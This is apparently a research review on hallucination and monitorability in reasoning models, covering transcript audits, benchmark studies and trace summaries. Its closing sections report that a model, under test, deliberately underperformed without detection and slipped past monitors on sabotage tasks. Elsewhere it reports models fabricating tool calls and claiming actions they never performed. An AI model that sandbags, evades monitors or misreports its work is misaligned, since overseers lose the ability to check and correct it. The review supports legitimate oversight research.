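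One of the published puzzles shows how little a summary may reveal about a model's reasoning. The model had to add a letter to the name of a European country and rearrange the result into the surname of a Turing Award winner. According to Gemini 2.5 Pro's summary, it wrote a program to test every winner and settled on Spain and Spinrad. The program was fabricated, and the pair is wrong because Spinrad has two more letters than Spain. The reply then gave the correct answer, Latvia and Valiant, but neither that answer nor the reasoning that led to it appears in the summary.

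The judge found that 42.6% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's traces on the location task mentioned cropping, zooming or other image processing. The researchers couldn't tell from the data Google returned whether any of this processing had happened, so they reported these claims separately.

### Searching 6,390 transcripts

An automated judge with a list of questions can process far more text than a person, but someone has to write the questions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran into this limit when it examined 6,390 transcripts of AI agents.

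The agents attempted cybersecurity exercises that required finding a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Nine models each made ten attempts at 71 exercises. Many transcripts were longer than 10,000 words. The Institute wanted to know whether its pass rates were trustworthy, so it looked for refusals and technical faults, not hallucinations.

Researchers first read a sample of failed attempts from ten exercises and noted anything odd. They then searched for some of what they had noted, using keywords to find exact phrases. For more flexible searches, they used GPT-4.1 to check one message at a time for a given statement, such as "the task can't be solved with the information provided", or an equivalent.

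This check worked well for problems the researchers had already noticed. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, called B4, contained the sentence "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". B4 had often submitted refusals through the tool for submitting flags, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Without the check, the Institute would have counted many refusals as evidence that B4 lacked the skill.

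The flexible searches covered refusing, giving up, and using odd or emotional language. None of these categories includes misreported progress, which the Institute mentions as something that pass rates can't reveal. The searches would have missed an agent that claimed to have tried 500 passwords after trying only three.

Adding "I tried every password" to the list would have let the searching model find the claim but not check it, because the model received the agent's messages one at a time, without the tool calls. The Institute had tried giving GPT-4.1 whole transcripts and found the results less reliable. Judges on DeltaBench also did worse with longer traces. To catch a fabricated action, a search has to compare the claim with the relevant part of the log, which may be hundreds of messages earlier.

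The searches also left out the agents' reasoning traces, which were a large share of the text for B4 and a newer model, B5. Both generated about as many reasoning tokens as output tokens. B5's transcripts matched almost none of the flexible searches, but more than three-quarters of its visible messages accompanying tool calls or replies were empty, so there was little text to search. The keyword search, which covered more transcripts, found a usage-policy warning in 31% of B5's transcripts.

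Cost limits how many patterns a team can search for. The Institute paid about £30 to search 90 failed attempts for one statement. At that price, searching all 6,390 transcripts would cost about £2,100 per statement, or somewhat less because successful attempts tended to be shorter. Twenty statements would cost around £40,000.

Simple statistics can sometimes expose a problem that nobody has described yet. A graph of transcript lengths showed that about 30% of B4's attempts had stopped at around 800 messages, and on closer inspection, 95% of the agent's messages in those attempts were refusals. The researchers had already seen B4 refuse in their manual review, but they would have found the refusals through the graph anyway. Fabricated actions are less likely to be found this way, because a transcript with an invented test may be no longer than one with a real test.

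Reading a random sample is slower than searching, but it puts a limit on how much the searches could have missed. If a careful reader finds no fabricated actions in 100 randomly chosen transcripts, up to about 3% of the collection could still contain them, at the usual 95% confidence level. In a collection of 6,390, that is about 190 transcripts. The Institute's own sample can't support this kind of estimate because it included only failures from ten exercises. The Institute recommends a proper sampling procedure for future reviews.

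## Does more reasoning bring more hallucination?

In 2025, OpenAI reported that o3 hallucinated more than its predecessor o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. DeepSeek, by contrast, reported that R1 did better on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Researchers have since argued about whether a model that reasons more also hallucinates more.

Yu and colleagues searched 58 sources for a clear demonstration that more reasoning brings more hallucination and didn't find one. The studies that seem to disagree often compare different things. Most of them also score the answer and not the trace, so they test the narrower question of whether reasoning makes answers less reliable, not how much false content the reasoning contains.

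### A test that needs two measurements

Suppose a developer changes one thing about a model, such as how long it may reason. Let ΔR be the resulting change in reasoning ability and ΔF the change in factual reliability, with both scored so that higher is better. The change has the feared effect if

ΔR > δ_R and ΔF < −δ_F

where δ_R and δ_F are the smallest gain and the smallest loss that matter. Researchers have to choose both before they see the results. The result must also be statistically secure, which means that the confidence region for the two changes together lies entirely beyond both margins.

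For example, suppose both margins are 2 points. If accuracy in mathematics rises from 60% to 68% and accuracy on factual questions falls from 70% to 64%, the change passes the test, provided the samples are large enough. If factual accuracy falls by the same amount but accuracy in mathematics rises by only 1 point, the change doesn't pass.

An experiment on reasoning length must use the same model and keep its other settings fixed. An experiment on training must start from the same model and keep the other training choices fixed. Each experiment must also use the same questions and evaluator throughout. Neither a longer trace nor the label "reasoning model" counts as better reasoning.

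Of the 58 sources, 34 came from the review's own collection and 24 from further searches. None of the 58 met the test, even when Yu and colleagues dropped the requirements about margins and statistical uncertainty.

This isn't evidence that reasoning is harmless. Yu and colleagues say explicitly that failing the test leaves the question unresolved. The sources in the review's table of leading candidates mostly fell short because they lacked a measurement or changed several things at once. One study compared whole training recipes. Another penalised long traces and measured how easy the traces were to monitor rather than factual reliability.

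The test also checks only for harm. An equally strict search for studies in which one change improved both reasoning and factual reliability might find none too, so "none of 58" isn't evidence in favour of reasoning.

### Twelve pairs of models

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the contradiction between o3 and R1. It compares twelve reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, and groups the reasoning models by how they were trained. The models had no source text to consult. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

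| Training of the reasoning model | Pairs | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on long traces, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Fine-tuning only, mostly on a stronger model's traces | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that models trained in both stages tend to hallucinate less and models trained in only one stage tend to hallucinate more. This would explain why R1 improved while other reasoning models got worse. But the groups also differ in their data, rewards and starting models, so the number of stages may not be the cause.

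The closest thing to a controlled comparison involves Qwen2.5-32B, which answered 64.1% of the TriviaQA questions correctly. A version trained only by reinforcement learning scored 58.5%, and one trained only on R1's traces scored 63.0%. Both did worse than the original, but we would need a version trained in both stages, and the set of models doesn't include one.

The Qwen3-32B pair is one model with its reasoning mode switched on and off, so it doesn't show the effect of training. Some of the gains are also tiny. An improvement of 0.6 points on SimpleQA is about 26 questions out of 4,326, which could easily be chance.

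Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of hallucination, because "I don't know" scores the same as an invented answer. Some of the models trained in one stage got stuck repeating the same flawed line of thought, or gave an answer that didn't match their reasoning. If a model recalls the right fact in its trace but answers with something else, its score falls even though the trace was sound. Yao and colleagues suspect that problems like these, caused by unstable reinforcement learning, account for much of the lost accuracy in the models trained that way.

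### The same model with more effort

A fairer comparison keeps the model fixed and changes how much it reasons. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on legal questions. Each conversation had three turns, and the models had to cite a source for every factual claim. A judge model then looked up the sources, reading the full text where it could. A claim counted as hallucinated if the source was wrong or didn't support it.

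The researchers checked up to five claims from each of 300 responses, for a maximum of 1,500 claims. The last column shows the approximate number of hallucinated claims that the rates imply.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Claims checked | Hallucination rate | Hallucinated claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | none | 1,267 | 46.4% | 588 |
| | low | 1,449 | 28.8% | 417 |
| | medium | 1,472 | 33.5% | 493 |
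| | high | 1,477 | 25.7% | 380 |
| Opus 4.5 | low | 1,184 | 46.2% | 547 |
| | medium | 1,389 | 44.7% | 621 |
| | high | 1,454 | 44.8% | 651 |

Turning on reasoning made a large difference for GPT-5.2, but raising the reasoning effort further had an uneven effect. The rise at medium effort may be noise, since the claims at each setting came from only 100 conversations.

With extra reasoning, Opus 4.5's hallucination rate barely changed, but its responses contained more claims, and the number of hallucinated claims rose by about 19%. The true increase is probably larger, because this estimate gives a response with twenty claims the same weight as one with five.

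HalluHard doesn't meet Yu and colleagues' test either. It has no separate measure of reasoning ability. The questions also weren't fully matched, because another model wrote each follow-up question after reading the conversation so far. If Opus cited different cases at high effort, it may have got different and perhaps harder questions in the next two turns.

A model can also reduce its hallucinations by declining to answer. In a separate test, Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about obscure or invented things. GPT-5.2 declined significantly more often with reasoning than without it, while the DeepSeek models showed the opposite trend.

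### Questions about things that don't exist

Jung and Gonen (2026) tested caution more directly in *PHANTOMBENCH*. They recombined parts of real names to make more than 60,000 names for things that don't exist. "Nuclear chemistry", for instance, became "entermolecule chemistry". They discarded any name that appeared in a web-scale collection of text, then asked models what the rest meant, when they originated and where they took place. They counted any response as a hallucination unless the model declined to answer.

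In tests at low and medium reasoning effort, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less at medium effort. Averaged over four types of question, its hallucination rate fell from 47% to 29% on invented terms and from 51% to 42% on invented events, places and creative works. The rate fell for every type of question.

These figures exclude runs in which the model hit the token limit before it gave an answer. This happened more often at higher effort, so the exclusions could distort the comparison between effort levels. For example, a model might answer all 100 questions at low effort and invent 50 of the answers. If at medium effort it finishes only 80 and invents 32 answers, its measured rate falls from 50% to 40%. But if all 20 unfinished runs would have ended in invented answers, the true rate would be 52%.

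Jung and Gonen also report that reasoning models hallucinated more than non-reasoning models. This held in most of their comparisons, but it depends heavily on which models are compared. Gemma 3 12B, a non-reasoning model, did worse on every type of question than two reasoning models, GPT-OSS-20B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. None of these models is a non-reasoning version of another, so the differences could come from almost anything in their training.

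A response that declines to answer may still contain hallucination. Jung and Gonen checked 64 such responses and found that 11 contained something false or invented about a related subject. Their benchmark would count all 11 as successes.

### Answers that thinking spoils

An average can also hide two opposite effects. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave five sizes of Qwen3 the same TriviaQA questions with thinking off and on, and counted how many answers changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. All figures are shares of the full set of questions.

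| Model size (parameters) | Right without thinking | Gained by thinking | Lost by thinking | Right with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 24.7% | 12.3% | 5.4% | 31.6% |
| 4 billion | 39.8% | 12.2% | 5.8% | 46.1% |
| 8 billion | 52.2% | 11.7% | 7.5% | 56.4% |
| 14 billion | 59.1% | 10.5% | 6.8% | 62.8% |
| 32 billion | 61.2% | 10.2% | 6.3% | 65.1% |

Thinking helped every model overall. But with thinking, the 8-billion-parameter model failed to correctly answer about one in seven of the questions it had got right without it. Wang and colleagues call these failures "thinking-induced hallucination".

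The last row matches the result in the earlier study almost exactly. Yao and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B scored 61.1% on TriviaQA without reasoning and 65.1% with it, and they counted this as evidence that reasoning reduces hallucination. Wang and colleagues got nearly the same totals but emphasized the 6.3% of questions on which reasoning did harm.

Some of the losses may be due to chance rather than thinking. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in either mode, its answer will change from right to wrong between two attempts a quarter of the time by chance, and from wrong to right just as often. Measuring how many losses thinking adds would require a comparison with the losses between two runs in the same mode. The overall gain is more reliable because chance changes in the two directions tend to cancel out. Yu and colleagues add that the prompts and sampling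 settings differed between the two modes, and that the study didn't measure reasoning ability separately.

The traces behind the lost answers often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "I'm getting confused". Wang and colleagues think that when a model is unsure of a fact, more thinking can't supply new evidence and may lead it to abandon the right answer. This is plausible. Mathematics is different because a model can rework a result from the question. But the traces behind the gained answers may contain the same phrases, since Von Recum and colleagues found that expressions of doubt often came before a recovery.

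Wang and colleagues also tried to remove the losses through training. Ordinary GRPO compares each attempt only with other attempts that use thinking. Their method, MARGO, puts attempts with and without thinking in the same group. Suppose right answers get a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1, and the model answers a question correctly 25% of the time with thinking and 75% of the time without. Among thinking attempts alone, the average reward is −0.5, so a right answer exceeds the average by 1.5. In an evenly mixed group, the average is 0, so a right answer exceeds it by only 1. Thinking therefore gets less reinforcement on questions where it lowers accuracy.

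MARGO reportedly made two Qwen3 models more accurate on factual questions while preserving their ability in mathematics. If that holds for other models, at least some of the harm that reasoning does to factual accuracy is avoidable.

### Reinforcement learning and invented tools

The strongest case for a trade-off comes from an experiment on fabricated actions. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) claims that reinforcement learning on reasoning makes models invent more tool calls. This is relevant to a suspected cause that Transluce couldn't test when o3 falsely claimed to have used a laptop.

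Yin and colleagues wrote requests covering 296 tools, each of which a model can answer only with a particular tool, such as a program that looks up the current time in a named town. In one condition the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response in both is to admit that the request is impossible. A judge model counted a response as a hallucination if the model made up a tool or used the wrong one.

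The researchers then trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use tools. One called tools directly, and the other had to write out its reasoning first. According to the paper, the data, the reward and all the training settings were the same for both.

| Model | Hallucination rate with no tool | Hallucination rate with an irrelevant tool | Reward on tool-use tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
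| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then call tools | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

This is a much better design than comparing finished models from different companies. The model that wrote out its reasoning performed better on the tasks it had trained for, but it also invented tools more than twice as often when none existed. Its instruction-following scores fell by less than 3 points on two tests, so a general decline in following instructions doesn't explain the increase.

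Here is how the comparison between the two trained models measures up to the test in Yu and colleagues' review.

| Requirement | Met? |
|---|---|
| One specified change | Yes, the written reasoning step |
| Same starting model and other training choices | Yes, as the paper describes them |
| Better reasoning | Partly, since the reward measures success at using tools |
| Lower factual reliability | Partly, since the benchmark measures invented or misused tools and not factual accuracy |
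| Margins and uncertainty | No margins chosen in advance or joint confidence region |

A second experiment has a better measure of reasoning. Yin and colleagues trained the same starting model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that involve no tools. The model's accuracy in mathematics and both hallucination rates rose during training. But they didn't train a version to answer without writing out its reasoning, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of reinforcement learning. If we treat the whole training run as the change, the experiment comes close to meeting the test. The main gap is again that inventing a tool isn't the same as getting a fact wrong.

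That gap matters more for some questions than for others. Yu and colleagues cite the paper as evidence about failures of action and leave it out of their table of leading candidates, which is consistent with their definition of factual reliability. But someone deciding whether to let a model run unattended might reasonably care more about invented tool results than about performance on TriviaQA.

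There are other reasons for caution. The model that reasoned also learned much more from its training, so it may invent tools because it had more practice at successful tool calls. Comparing the two versions at a point in training where they get the same reward would help test this. In the irrelevant-tool condition, the prompt for reasoning models also includes an instruction to think and then make function calls, which must push a model towards making a call even when no useful tool is available.

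Yin and colleagues saw smaller effects when they turned on thinking in existing models. With no tool available, Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate rose from 4.1% to 5.4%, a difference of about four requests. The increase with an irrelevant tool is much harder to dismiss, from 36.2% to 56.8%.

The paper is inconsistent about the strength of its conclusion. In some places it describes reasoning and tool hallucination as "associated", and in others it states that reinforcement learning on reasoning inherently increases tool hallucination. The matched comparison supports a causal claim about one small model and one training method, but it doesn't show that the increase is inherent.

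Yin and colleagues tried two ways to fix the problem. Telling the trained model not to use tools it hadn't been given lowered its hallucination rate when no tool was available only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and invented responses lowered the rate to 55.8%, but also lowered the reward from 0.45 to 0.34. They see this as a fundamental trade-off between reliability and ability, but it might equally be a limitation of the one training method they tried.

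### What 200 independent steps would do

The belief that longer reasoning must contain more errors has some simple arithmetic behind it. If each step has a probability p of introducing an error, and the steps are independent, the chance that a trace of n steps contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.5% and n = 200, this is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Steps | Expected errors | Chance of at least one error |
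|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 200 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 99% |

Real traces differ from this in several ways, one of which is that models can correct their own errors. Suppose the model catches and fixes 80% of its errors before it answers. The chance that a step introduces an error that is never corrected falls to 0.1%, and the chance that a 200-step trace contains an uncorrected error when the model answers falls to 18%. An annotator who counts every false statement, including those the model later corrected, would still find at least one in 63% of the traces.

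A trace can also grow longer because the model checks its work. A step such as "let me check that division" adds no factual claim and may remove an error. Going from 100 steps to 200 should make a model's answers more reliable if the extra steps are checks, but probably not if they recall another hundred facts about an obscure singer. Gekhman and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped their models recall answers, even though traces with wrong facts were less accurate.

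Errors also depend on one another. Suppose nine traces in ten contain no errors and the tenth contains ten because the model misunderstood the question. The average is still one error per 200-step trace, or 0.5% of steps, but only 10% of traces contain an error, instead of the 63% expected if errors were independent.

If later steps reuse each original error and this produces three more false steps, about 2% of steps are false instead of 0.5%, but the share of traces with at least one error stays at roughly 63%.

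Finally, it is difficult to learn much from sorting ordinary traces by length, because length isn't assigned at random. Models write more when a question is hard, and hard questions produce more errors at any length. Models also write more when they go back to fix a mistake. This is true whether sorting shows a strong trend or no trend, as in Rahmanian and colleagues' class diagrams.

Yu and colleagues suggest a better experiment. Researchers would give a model the same opening of a trace every time, then vary how many unchecked claims it adds, how much it verifies, and when it has to stop. They would count both the errors it corrects and the new ones it makes.

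## What readers make of a full trace and of a summary

A longer trace takes more work to read, whether or not it makes the model more accurate. Most readers have no answer key, codebook or second annotator, so they look at the reasoning to decide whether to believe the answer. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Seeing the Reasoning* that people use displayed reasoning mainly to check outputs and to decide how far to trust them.

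The evidence so far suggests that most people are bad at finding errors in a reasoning trace. Summaries and shorter traces might help, but both can remove the text that would reveal an error.

### Ten logic problems with a chatbot

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, ran a preregistered experiment, which means that they fixed their hypotheses in advance. They gave 559 people ten problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam. Each participant had a chatbot next to the problem and had to consult it at least once before answering. There were three groups:

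- 187 people saw only the chatbot's answer.
- 183 people saw a full reasoning trace, then could press a button to see the answer.
- 189 people saw a short summary of the reasoning together with the answer.

The researchers chose problems on which the chatbots were right only half the time, so a participant who always copied the chatbot's answer would score 5.

| Average per person | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
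|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Problems they thought they had solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Confidence in their own answers | 81% | 81% | 83% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |
| Length of session | 43 min | 51 min | 59 min |

In the study by Fernandes and colleagues, the group that saw the full trace scored significantly lower than the groups that saw a summary or no reasoning, and those two groups' scores did not detectably differ. The researchers had predicted that seeing any kind of reasoning would improve scores. Both groups that saw reasoning trusted the AI more than the group that didn't.

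The full-trace group also overestimated its scores the most, by 2.44 problems compared with 1.74 for the answer-only group. But the two groups' estimates were nearly identical, so the difference comes from the full-trace group's lower scores, which its members didn't notice.

People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. If we compare one of a person's correct answers with one of their wrong ones, the person was more confident in the correct one only 56% to 59% of the time, depending on the group (counting ties as half). The researchers also computed the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a person's confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Someone who reported 50% every time would score 0.25. All three groups did worse, at 0.29, 0.34 and 0.30.

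Participants filled in a questionnaire about how much they planned, monitored and evaluated their own thinking while working with AI. Those who reported doing more of this overestimated their scores by slightly more.

### How people used the reasoning

The participants' descriptions suggest why the traces didn't help. In the full-trace group, 35% relied mainly on the chatbot for answers and 31% followed the trace through the problem. Only 21% worked out an answer first and then compared it with the model's reasoning. Another 10% found the trace a burden, and one of them asked the model to "dumb it down".

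In the summary group, 29% compared the reasoning with their own and 28% relied mainly on the chatbot. These differences are modest and depend on how the researchers sorted free-text comments, so they are weak evidence that a summary makes people think harder.

Differences between the groups other than the traces' length may explain the lower scores. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5's full traces, so the researchers used the smaller gpt-oss-20b for the full-trace group and GPT-5 for the other two groups. They matched the two models' scores on the ten problems, but participants could ask unlimited follow-up questions, and those who challenged a wrong answer may have got a better reply from GPT-5. The full-trace group also saw the reasoning before the answer, while the summary group saw both together.

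Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge the differences in model and presentation. They consider it safer to compare the summary with the answer alone, because GPT-5 produced both. In that comparison, the summary increased trust without improving performance. *Evaluating the False Trust* (2026) found a similar result in another user study, where reasoning traces made people more likely to accept a model's answer whether it was right or wrong.

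### From solving problems to auditing traces

Someone who audits a trace has to find its false statements, while the participants in this experiment were scored on choosing the right option. If a trace misstates a rule of logic but still reaches the right option, a participant who copies the answer gets the point, but an auditor who accepts the trace has missed an error. An auditor may also spot a wrong date in a trace about a problem they couldn't solve themselves.

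Auditors also know that they are looking for errors, which should make them more suspicious, and they can't save effort by adopting the model's answer. Fernandes and colleagues didn't ask participants to mark false statements, so we can't tell from the study how many they would have found. Its most useful lesson for auditing is probably that a reviewer's confidence in a trace, or report of having read it carefully, is weak evidence that the trace is sound. Planting a few known errors among the traces would be a better check on the reviewer.

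In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested how well people find errors in reasoning traces. They had GPT-5 solve problems in six formats, including a plain step-by-step trace, a plan followed by its execution, and a list of subproblems. They planted one error in each of 42 correct traces and asked 50 people to find the errors. Participants preferred the formats with plans and subproblems, but they were better at detecting and locating errors in the plain traces. The preferred formats also led to more false alarms on correct traces, and participants trusted these formats highly but were not very willing to verify them.

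For the questions that combine several facts, Lim and colleagues planted errors in only two of the formats, including the list of subproblems. If those errors were harder to find, the overall figures would make the list look worse than it is, so the researchers also report results for each set of questions separately.

A bigger limitation is that the traces averaged about four steps. A reader can check four steps one by one, but one of DeepSeek-R1's class-diagram traces has perhaps 190 sentences. Plans and headings might be more useful in a trace that long, because the reader has to find the right place before checking anything. Tools such as ReasoningLens are built on that assumption, but an experiment on four-step traces can't test it.

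In *Evaluating the False Trust*, participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones only when they saw arguments both for and against the model's answer. An ordinary trace usually ends with an argument for one answer, so readers who want the case against it have to construct it themselves.

### What a summary leaves out

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) asked people to rate several kinds of reasoning text, and R1's raw traces came last for predictability, comprehensibility and apparent faithfulness. Readers found summaries of those traces easier to follow, and the summaries also seemed more faithful to them. But a summary is made from the trace, so it can't be a more faithful record of the model's reasoning than the trace is.

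The summary group in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment took the longest of the three groups, although a summary should also be quicker to read. The times include questionnaires and any further conversation with the chatbot, so people may have saved time on reading and spent it on something else.

Yu and colleagues point out that a summary can help someone check an answer, especially someone who hasn't seen the prompt. But it hides any error in the steps it omits, and the loss can be large.

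Suppose a trace has 190 sentences, 6 of them false, and a summary keeps 10, including 2 of the false ones. A perfect auditor would find 6 errors in the trace but only 2 in the summary. The share of false sentences would rise from about 3% to 20%, so the model would look better by error count and much worse by error rate. This assumes that the summary copies sentences unchanged, since an auditor would find no errors if the summariser had corrected both.

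Summaries probably don't leave things out at random. A summary that keeps only the steps that led to the answer, like those in Wu and colleagues' method, drops the errors in abandoned branches, so it can't show how often the model invents things. Researchers could measure the loss by summarising traces in which people have already marked the errors, such as those in DeltaBench, and counting how many of those errors still appear in the summaries.

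### Training for shorter traces

A developer can instead train the model to write less. One simple method subtracts a penalty for length from the reward:

reward = c − λ × L

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the number of tokens in the trace, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 0.0001, a correct trace of 3,000 tokens earns 0.7 and a correct trace of 1,000 tokens earns 0.9. Training then favours the shorter one.

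A model trained with a length penalty can save tokens by dropping needless repetition, but also by dropping a remark such as "the user seems to want B, so I'll look for reasons to choose B", which isn't needed to produce the answer but is what an evaluator would want to see. Yu and colleagues, citing Little's *Length Penalties Make Chain-of-Thought Less Monitorable* (2026), say that such training can remove cues that monitors rely on, with little loss of accuracy. A developer who tracked only accuracy and cost would therefore see an improvement.

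After a developer summarises a trace, an auditor with the right access can still go back to the original. But when training shortens the trace itself, even the developer can't inspect the missing text, because it was never written.

Monitoring cues mostly concern misbehaviour, so the finding doesn't directly show that hallucinations become harder to detect. A shorter trace might contain fewer false claims simply because it contains fewer claims. But if the model stops writing out its intermediate values, a checker can no longer find the wrong remainder in a calculation like the 1024 problem. Long traces don't guarantee useful cues either. In Anthropic's experiment with hints, the traces that didn't mention the hint were longer on average.

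### Legibility and coverage

Developers need a way to measure whether a change in training has made traces less useful to readers. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes two scores, each from 0 to 4. *Legibility* measures whether a person can follow the text without outside help, in the language of the question. *Coverage* measures whether the trace contains all the reasoning the person would need to reach the model's answer.

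A language model does the scoring. Its prompt contains the definitions, a description of each score, the reasons behind the rules, and worked examples. The table summarises the examples for a question that asks for the longest side of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. The final answer is 5 in every example.

| Trace | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names Pythagoras' theorem and does all the arithmetic | 4 | 4 |
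| The same reasoning in German, for a question in English | 0 | 4 |
| All the arithmetic, without naming the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| Only "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" | 4 | 2 |
| The numbers appear as clouds and birdsong | 2 | 2 |
| The full correct reasoning, then a switch to "Newton's law of triangles", which gives 2.92 | 4 | 4 |

In the last trace, the model rejects a correct result by citing a made-up "Newton's law of triangles." The trace still gets full marks for legibility and coverage, because legibility doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is correct, and coverage requires only that the necessary steps appear somewhere.

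The rules suit the scores' purpose. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind want to help people monitor a model for signs of harmful intent. A monitor can flag a bad plan if the model writes it out in readable language, even if other statements in the trace are false. For someone checking for hallucinations, high coverage means that there is something to check, but it doesn't predict whether they will find any.

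The scores also apply only to correct answers on difficult tasks. Emmons and colleagues argue that on an easy question the trace may be an explanation added afterwards, and that a wrong answer may reflect confusion rather than hidden reasoning. The scores therefore leave out any trace in which a false claim led to a wrong answer, including R1's trace about RFC 3866. If the model in the example had answered 6, the rater wouldn't have scored its trace.

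The researchers tested the rater by damaging good traces. Encoding the text or rewriting it in a fictional language reduced legibility to between 0% and 50% of the maximum, and removing important steps reduced coverage. They then scored five models on hard science, mathematics and puzzle questions. Legibility ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% and coverage from 95.3% to 99.4%.

R1 scored 99.2% for legibility, although human readers in the other study found its traces the hardest to understand of those they saw. These results can both be right, because a text can make sense sentence by sentence and still be exhausting to read. The legibility rater was a language model, which doesn't get tired, so the high scores show that it could follow the traces but not that a person would finish reading one.

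Some of the rater's comments are more relevant to hallucination than its scores are. They describe Qwen3 235B apparently guessing a crucial step and hiding the guess, and claiming to recall intermediate results from textbooks without explaining them. An auditor would want to check those claims first. Emmons and colleagues advise developers not to train models on the scores, since a model could learn to score well without becoming easier to monitor.

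### What developers show in 2026

The most widely used commercial products show summaries or nothing. GPT-5 provides a summary, which ChatGPT typically puts in a menu that the user can open. Fernandes and colleagues cite Anthropic, among other developers, for the same approach. Google also returns summaries of Gemini's reasoning. Full traces come mainly from open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss.

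Chen and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models, eight of whom said they reviewed traces sometimes or often. But the researchers add that general users lack an established way to inspect reasoning, because products such as ChatGPT often hide the intermediate steps.

Developers can read much more than their users can. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, describes internal monitoring of the model's full records, including its chains of thought. It also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks.

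OpenAI adds that these results come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and it considers Astra better aligned than Sol overall. Shorter traces don't seem to fully explain the decline. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card's statement that monitorability is significantly lower "across most output token lengths".

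Future models may put less of their reasoning into words. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that can pass text through the same layers repeatedly before producing the next token, so more of the reasoning can happen without being written down. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies following its example and taking the technique further, until people couldn't read a model's reasoning steps at all.

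Astra's lower monitorability makes some of its hallucinations harder to explain, though it doesn't mean that Astra hallucinates more. If a model falsely claims to have run a test, an incriminating line in its trace may be the only sign that the claim was deliberate, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely to write such a line. OpenAI says the results also show the importance of developing ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought.
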